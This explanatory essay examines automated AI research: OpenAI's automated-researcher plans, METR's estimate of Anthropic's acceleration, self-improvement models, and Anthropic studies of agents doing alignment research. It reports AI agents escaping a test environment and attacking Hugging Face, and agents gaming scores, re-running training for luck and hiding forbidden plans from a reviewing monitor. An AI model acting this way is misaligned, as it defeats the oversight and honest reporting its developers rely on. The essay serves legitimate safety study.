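# Trusting automated AI research: the unsolved technical problems and the questions of governance

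## What is an automated researcher, and what would it mean to trust one?

An automated researcher is an AI system that plans, runs and interprets research projects with little human direction. The research is mostly on AI itself, and includes writing the code that trains a new model, running experiments on the model, and testing whether it is safe to use. OpenAI hopes to have such a system by March 2028 and wants it to work on making later AI safe.

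The central part of that safety work is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations unlike its training. Those unfamiliar situations cause most of the difficulty. Engineers produce a modern model's behaviour by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, rather than by writing it down rule by rule. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the result as "grown more than designed". As an example of what can go wrong, he cites a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on a computer by themselves) broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents obeyed one limit, against manipulating people to get access, but violated the spirit of values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

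Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, where a system tries to accomplish the goal in front of it, from value alignment, where it holds to general principles even when its instructions are unclear or its surroundings unfamiliar. Neither is the same as competence, since, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out, an aligned system may be too stupid to do what it is trying to do. Goal alignment also doesn't make a system good, since a system aligned with a scammer would run his phishing campaign.

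Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors. Whether it has already started depends on the definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, and by that definition it is well under way.

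### The intern and the researcher

In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an intermediate stage it had set itself, an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, even one that would take an experienced scientist several days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a model or stop. They also still step in often. OpenAI estimates that agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October.

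The company is vaguer about the stage after that. In its September post, it promises an automated AI researcher that can "work under human supervision", but doesn't say who would choose the research questions. The common reading that the system would choose them comes from the press. In the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Pachocki, quoted in The Decoder on the same plan, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" but wants people in charge and "setting the goals".

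Both descriptions can be true. A person might set the goal, such as making the next model deceive its users less often, while the system settles the many smaller questions of what to try, what to measure and when to give up. But the line between a goal and a smaller question is not always clear, and a person who names a broad goal and reads a summary at the end has directed little of the research.

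### Where the plan came from

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that researchers stop trying to solve the whole alignment problem in advance and aim instead for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a term he borrowed from start-ups. This would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the work of aligning the more capable systems after it. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet. Leike also thought that people could use it without being able to do its work themselves, because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one, so a researcher could ask a model for a hundred proposals and keep the best.

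A year later, OpenAI set up a team to pursue the proposal, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the goal as "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and gave them four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Existing training methods relied on people supervising a model, and OpenAI expected those methods to fail once models became smarter than the people supervising them.

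The team planned to train the researcher using AI systems to help judge work too difficult for people to judge alone. It would then use automated searches to look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the researcher's internal workings. To test the whole procedure, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them. If all this worked, OpenAI would use vast amounts of computing power to run the researcher, which would do the remaining research.

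The team "collapsed", as Transformer put it, in 2024, before its four years were up. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic and still supports automating alignment research. Transformer quotes him as saying that nobody is ready to align systems smarter than people, but that it is "much easier" to build a model as good at alignment research as its makers, one "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". OpenAI still supports the idea too, and its September post gives automated alignment research as one reason for building an automated researcher.

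### Why anyone would want this

The argument for automating safety research is about speed. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI systems help make AI more capable, which produces still better systems. In the other, better AI systems help make AI safe. If the capability loop takes off while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, they will probably run out of time. Transformer cites an estimate that about a hundred researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and that the number had risen sixfold by 2025, to about six hundred worldwide. Time may also be short. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and co-inventor of a standard training method, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as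 AI begins to automate AI research, according to the introduction to his November lectures (Christiano, 2026, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Carlsmith has a second argument, which doesn't depend on a race. People could work out how to build a safe superintelligence unaided, or they could first build an AI that does alignment research at the level of top human experts and then work it out together. Building the expert-level researcher is no harder than building the aligned superintelligence. So if people can succeed unaided, they can also succeed with the AI's help, and they may be able to succeed with its help even if they can't alone. The logic seems right, but it covers only what people could build, not whether they could tell that they had built it. A laboratory that wrongly believes it has a sound automated researcher may be worse off than one that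 knows it has none.

Carlsmith accepts that the argument could fail if alignment turns out to need only a small amount of human work, or if governments and companies slow AI down for long enough, but he would not rely on either. In 2022, Leike raised a different objection to his own proposal, that a system able to speed up alignment research may be very close to one that speeds up capability research even more, because the daily work is so similar. He answered that capability research would be automated anyway, which is a fair answer only if nobody can slow that automation down.

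One can accept the plan and still keep people involved in it. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the point where humans no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. He argues that even in a fully automated process, people could read the work as it appears and step in when they find a fault. People disagree about whether companies would stop short of a hand-off. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi notes that Leike disavows any plan to let AI systems take charge, but complains that the companies have no real alternative to doing so.

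### Three kinds of alignment work

In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Cotton-Barratt argues that they differ both in what it takes to automate them and in how much damage a subtly misaligned system could do in each.

Empirical alignment research consists of experiments on how training and testing affect an AI system's behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a typical task of this sort. An agent searches the literature, proposes a training method that might make a model less deceptive, trains the model for about half an hour, scores it on public tests of deception, and tries again. If the winning method has only taught the model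 to pass those tests, without anyone noticing, the laboratory will rely on a fix that doesn't work. That could be serious, but it is one fix for one fault, and other people can repeat the experiment or try the model on a different test, as Chen and colleagues did.

All this assumes that the tests measure deception. Deciding what counts as deception and how to measure it is part of conceptual alignment research, which covers the theory and judgement about what to aim for, how to measure it and why a method should work. In practice the same people often do both jobs, but Cotton-Barratt puts the design of tests on the conceptual side. He considers conceptual work harder to automate because it offers no verifiable signal of progress. If an automated researcher designs a test that detects outright lies but misses true statements chosen to mislead, every later experiment that uses the test will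 favour models that mislead in that way, even if the experiments are otherwise flawless.

Transformer offers a parallel from medicine. A prominent 2006 paper containing clear evidence of fraud helped cement a theory about the cause of Alzheimer's disease, and the theory guided the field for nearly twenty years, possibly in the wrong direction. The comparison isn't exact because the paper was empirical, but it did harm as flawed conceptual work can, by shaping what other scientists thought worth testing.

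Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt calls it engineering, as distinct from empirical research, which is science. One example is going through the training data for a company's next model and removing whatever might teach it bad habits. A hidden error in this work ends up inside the model. Scientists can retract a paper, but a company that doesn't know its model has picked up a bad trait has no reason to retrain it, and the model may go on to vet the training data for its successor. Anthropic warns that under full recursive self-improvement, the rare faults of present models could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood".

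Cotton-Barratt also sees a hopeful version, in which a model that cares enough about being aligned actively helps to improve itself, and each round of changes brings it closer to alignment. This would work only if the model were sound enough at the start, and he concedes that it would be hard to be confident of that.

### Four meanings of trust

AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast episode from the month OpenAI launched its Superalignment team, summed up the team's aim as "a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher". OpenAI's statement of the goal had said only "roughly human-level". The added word "trustworthy" could mean four different things.

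Trusting an automated researcher could mean trusting its ability to run experiments competently and notice its own mistakes. Good intentions don't guarantee this ability. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, found glaring problems that the model had failed to mention but identified immediately when asked.

Trusting an automated researcher could mean believing that its aims are sound. A capable researcher with the wrong aims might sabotage its results or secretly hold back its best work.

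Trusting an automated researcher could also mean that people can check its results, by examining either the research itself or the process that produced it. An able and well-meaning system might still produce a correct proof or safety argument that nobody can follow, and the system's makers would have no way of knowing that it was correct.

Trusting an automated researcher could also mean believing that the people who direct it are entitled to do so. Testing the system cannot settle this, because it is a judgement about people and institutions.

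A made-up case shows how this last meaning differs from the others. An interior ministry tells an automated researcher to develop a model that identifies likely protest organisers from telephone records. The researcher is highly competent, pursues exactly the aim it was given, has no hidden purposes and reports its failures candidly. The ministry can easily check the results against a list of organisers the police already know. But no law permits the project and no court knows about it. The ministry can trust its researcher in every technical sense, but citizens have no reason to trust either of them. Anthropic similarly says that in a future where people still set the directions and judge the results, the same productivity gains could serve the "authoritarian surveillance of whole populations".

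A system with Pachocki's value alignment might refuse the order, but then somebody has decided which orders it refuses, most likely the company that trained it, and we can ask the same question of that company as we asked of the ministry. Pachocki treats this as a separate worry. He writes that work that once took thousands of experts will be within reach of "a few people operating a large computer", and he wants to prevent the extreme concentration of power that could follow. OpenAI made a similar separation in 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team to work on the technical problem and listed "new institutions for governance" as another need.

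## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

At the leading developers, AI agents now write much of the code and help run the experiments, while people choose the projects and step in when the work goes wrong. It is harder to say how much this speeds up research overall. A company can count lines of code or hours of agent time, but neither measures progress, and until recently almost nobody outside the companies had seen the data that would show how fast research was advancing.

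### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

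Anthropic showed METR far more than outsiders normally see. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, headcount and spending on agents, staff surveys, and about fifteen interviews with key staff. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

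METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into one number. The index uses item response theory, a method examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, from the pattern of results, so a model can get a score without taking every test. According to hugobowne's page of online notes, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Little data connects the internal tests with the public ones, so nobody can compare Anthropic's scores directly with those Epoch publishes.

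On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judges overall that the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. At those rates, a year of work would yield about sixteen months or three years of progress at the old pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

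The result depends partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a lower estimate, 1.7, before METR added the newest models. An analysis from earlier in the year had reached almost the same figure as METR's. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic split its trend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. But the scores had followed a straight line until one model, Mythos Preview, jumped above it, and a single model is weak evidence of a trend. The later models make a lasting change of pace more plausible than a one-off jump.

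### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being the cause, because the trend steepens around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours at a time.

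METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR also thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant rather than from fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. One researcher described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In that example people still supply the ideas and choose which to pursue, but they spend less effort on the ones that fail.

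Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they do. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

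McCandlish's second reason is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, as METR concedes. The unpublished evidence may also be inconclusive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret it.

### Why twelve times faster is not twelve times faster

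Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number. In interviews and informal Slack polls, people who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. A few months earlier, they had said about half that for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, Infobae reports, and a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own previous research on how poorly calibrated such answers are. In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much the value of the work had increased were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees gave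 the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier research.

Experiments, by contrast, can understate how much AI helps. METR (2026) found that in a trial where software developers had to do some of their tasks without AI, 30% to 50% of the developers kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without it. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial probably understates the benefit. The true gain for an individual could therefore be well below what people report and still be larger than what trials find.

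But suppose that the twelvefold figure were right for the tasks AI helps with. The company would still not move twelve times as fast, because the rest of the work takes as long as it did before. Let *s* be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *k* the number of times faster that this share becomes. The whole job then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of the work twelvefold. In a job that used to take 100 days, 80 days of work would shrink to 6.7. The other 20 days would not change, so the job would take 26.7 days, which is 3.75 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed fivefold. If AI sped up only about 55% of the work twelvefold, the whole job would go twice as fast.

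The formula assumes that the remaining work is indispensable and gets no faster, and that nobody changes the mix of tasks. In practice, researchers do change the mix. If experiments take less work to run, they may run ten rather than spend a week choosing one, and the formula will then understate the benefit. It will overstate the benefit if people must spend more time checking the agents' work. Progress also depends on computing power and on whether good ideas are getting harder to find, so a team that works 3.75 times as fast may not improve its models 3.75 times as fast.

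Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, approached the same problem using data on code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that, if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with him. He notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

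A comment on Kwa's post explains why the eightfold figure is odd. Suppose that each research result needs a fixed amount of code, and that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if coding now took no time, the researcher could produce only twice as many results, which would need only twice as much code. So if code output really rose eightfold, either coding used to take much more than half the time, or researchers have found ways to replace other work with code, or much of the new code is less useful than the old. Another commenter describes testing more product ideas in code but finding good ones about as often as before, which resembles the last possibility.

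### What the agents spend their time on

OpenAI's September figures on its "research intern" mostly measure how much researchers use agents. OpenAI reported that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

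The 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. One agent running day and night fills three eight-hour workdays, so the figure doesn't mean that each researcher has the equivalent of three extra colleagues. An agent can also spend those hours on an approach that doesn't work.

In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of this, and more technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025, although the company also had much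 more computing power by then.

Over six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that as agents take over the easy parts of research, the parts hardest to automate will become the bottleneck, which is what the formula above expresses.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which is closer to a measure of responsibility. By its estimate, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Rodriguez describes this work as research that Claude does end to end, but people still supervise it and may be the ones who notice when a project goes wrong, so the figure does not conflict with what Anthropic's staff told METR about assistance. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that extends this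 short trend a long way: Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and nearly all of it could be automatic by the end of that year.

Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, and OpenAI used an AI agent to decide which tasks had succeeded. This is probably the only practical way to assess so many tasks, but it means that the figures on how much research AI can do already rely on AI's judgement of research.

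Counts of code and agent hours don't measure the quality of the research. An agent could carry out every technical step of a project and still produce a result that an expert would reject.

### The sceptics

The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks make AI look far more capable than it is at real work. METR tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, its chart reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Naam compared such figures with data on how agents performed when researchers at OpenAI and Google gave them their own tasks. He found that, at the same success rate, agents could handle tasks of about sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, even after he had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates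 that forecasts extending METR's chart overestimate the length of real tasks agents can complete by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, and he finds that the gap is widening.

METR's report on Anthropic doesn't resolve this objection, because its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR says that the focus on easily verified tasks might make the improvement look larger than it is. Naam's numbers don't refute METR's estimate, though, since an agent that reliably handles only sixteen-minute tasks can save a researcher a great deal of time if the researcher starts dozens of these tasks and steps in when one fails. His evidence counts more strongly against forecasts that agents will soon run long projects alone.

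Toby Ord, a philosopher, accepts the scores but interprets the curve differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't fully answer this, because compute can grow steadily over the years and still increase sharply from one run to the next. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. He may be right, but outsiders have no way to check.

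Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other developers' models instead of its own earlier ones, and METR accepts that the company may simply have been catching up. Epoch AI found that the best score across all developers on its public index had already begun to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The pace of progress therefore nearly doubled well before agents could do much research, so a doubling alone doesn't show that AI caused it. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced by what he found.

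Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's response about training compute addresses only one of those inputs. METR's 80% figure could still be right despite this objection, but the argument for it is in the redacted pages.

In May, Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off trend on the public index. METR has since given a better answer to that argument. Anthropic's scores have kept climbing at the faster rate with its newer internal models, at least on Anthropic's own tests. On the evidence so far, progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, and AI is probably responsible for part of that. The evidence is much weaker for a precise doubling with four-fifths of it due to AI.

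### Would the speed-up feed on itself?

A company can start working twice as fast and then stay at that speed for years. Recursive self-improvement becomes explosive only if each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. Better AI does more research per month, but each improvement also takes more research than the last, because the easy discoveries are made first. Improvements therefore arrive sooner only if the research done per month grows faster than the research each improvement requires.

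A simple model compares the rising difficulty of AI research with the growing speed of the AI that does it. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the quality of AI software *r* times. Doubling the quality then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI doing the research is now twice as good and works twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

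If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. If *r* is 0.8, it takes about 1.19 times as long. Starting from a first doubling that takes a year, the times in months are:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| Third | 9.5 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 24.0 |
| Total | 48.3 | 87.4 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as good. They take about four years in the case with *r* above 1 and more than seven in the case with *r* below 1. If *r* were exactly 1, every doubling would take a year. With *r* above 1, the formula produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is a little over nine years in the faster case. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

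In the model, AI does all the research, software twice as good does research twice as fast, *r* stays constant, and the supply of computing power neither grows nor slows experiments. The first assumption is far from true today. Under the bottleneck formula, research can never go more than five times as fast if people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, however good the software becomes. The loop can keep accelerating only if AI takes over that work too.

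METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't determine the value of *r*. It compares the pace before and after October 2025, while people still directed the work and Anthropic's computing power was growing. The pace could have doubled whether *r* was above or below 1. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR in July 2026, discussed a new paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. METR's later finding of a faster pace doesn't settle that question.

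METR investigated whether algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments might hold back progress over the next twelve months. It saw no sign of a significant bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it isn't confident in its final view.

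## Which alignment research can already be handed to AI systems?

AI agents can already do useful alignment research on problems where a trustworthy score shows whether a method has worked. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) borrows Carlsmith's phrase "number-go-up tasks" for such problems. Laboratories could delegate them even to systems they don't trust, because anyone can check the number.

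Much alignment research has no such number. A task is hard to supervise when it has no clear test of success and human judgement errs systematically on it. An example is predicting whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that work on these tasks will contain undetected errors, whether people or AI agents do it.

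In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which agents ran alignment research from the first idea to the final result. Both studies used problems that could be scored, and some agents in each tried to cheat the scoring.

### Repairing ten known faults

In August, Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models, one fault at a time. Five of the faults were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), making claims the source doesn't support, revealing private information, lying, and presenting guesses with confidence. The other five were social bias, power seeking, obeying instructions hidden in a document, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring).

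For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research and described the methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Five more agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the latest results, then chose a method. It had to write a short paper explaining the method before testing it, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model, a separate program scored the result, and the agent shared the result with the others.

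The score came from three to five public benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

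According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Those figures come from benchmarks the agents were trying to beat, so the results on other tests matter more. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents, and models trained with the top method outscored the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. The improvements mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI model invents awkward scenarios, questions the target over several turns and grades its behaviour. When agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

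The check for side effects was weaker. Anthropic reports that the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities, but scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because, with only 200 questions, the check could not reliably distinguish drops of that size from chance, so it could rule out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

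Chen and colleagues originally called the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. This is more accurate because researchers had already defined all ten faults and built tests for them. The agents would have had no test to work with if a fault were too new or too rare for anyone to have written one. The study also did not establish whether the fixes would survive if a developer later trained the model heavily on other tasks.

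### The agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose their own methods. The participants had up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The researchers and the agents worked under different conditions. Each researcher submitted a written proposal and could not improve it after seeing a score. The agents got a score after every attempt and made roughly 150 attempts per fault. The highest of 150 noisy scores will be partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

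In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. That difference looks especially large, but the best human proposal would have closed somewhere above 60%, since Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than that proposal.

In another experiment, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 more. The two groups did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. But both groups had read the same literature, which is full of human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents were very good at choosing and tuning known methods, but the study is weaker evidence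 that they can find new ones.

Some of the agents also cheated. A monitor, again Opus 4.8, read about 1,600 transcripts of their work and flagged 39, some for more than one reason. In 26, an agent re-ran the same training hoping for a luckier score. In ten, the training data imitated the format of a test, and in eight, the agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed its code. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not reveal them.

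### A weaker model corrects a stronger one

The August study also included a trial closer to what Anthropic might eventually want, which is for an AI system to align its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

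The best solution used just over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic calls "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure. That comparison favors the agent, because Anthropic's procedure also has to deal with many problems outside the ten in the study, such as political bias. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to improve its results under Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent test, as it had been for the small models. The trial shows that a weaker model can make a stronger one do much better on an audit, at least when people have chosen the audit, but not that 2,000 examples could replace the rest of the training.

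### Weak teachers and strong students

If AI systems become smarter than people, human supervisors will, like Sonnet 5, be training something more capable than themselves. Researchers study this problem with weak-to-strong training, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the smarter AI. The small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the large model learns from those labels. Ideally, the large model learns the intended task without copying the small model's errors.

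The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct labels instead. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of a test right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

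In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the earlier of Anthropic's two studies. They asked agents to raise the PGR on a task where models judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, those PGRs would correspond to student scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

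The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly practising on the test. Some trained a model many times from different random starting points and kept whichever version happened to score best. Others found ways to get the right answers without any weak-to-strong training. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it every time. On coding problems, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing their answer to a single question and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

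The methods worked less well on new material in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths, but only 0.47 on checking code. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was poor there.

Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, and found no significant improvement. Its two accounts differ on which method this was. The April announcement calls it the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues describe a method that had scored only 0.78 in the original experiment, and report a gain of half a point, within the noise. If Wen and colleagues are right, we can't infer from this failure how the best method would do at that scale. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the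 model knew, but they also observe that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

People still helped with the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human result but well short of 0.97. People also designed the score and caught the agents gaming it, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark overlooks when he calls proposing research directions "the only meaningful role" that people played (Import AI, 2026). Those other roles may last longer than proposing directions, since human directions made no difference in the August study.

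### Scoring the researchers

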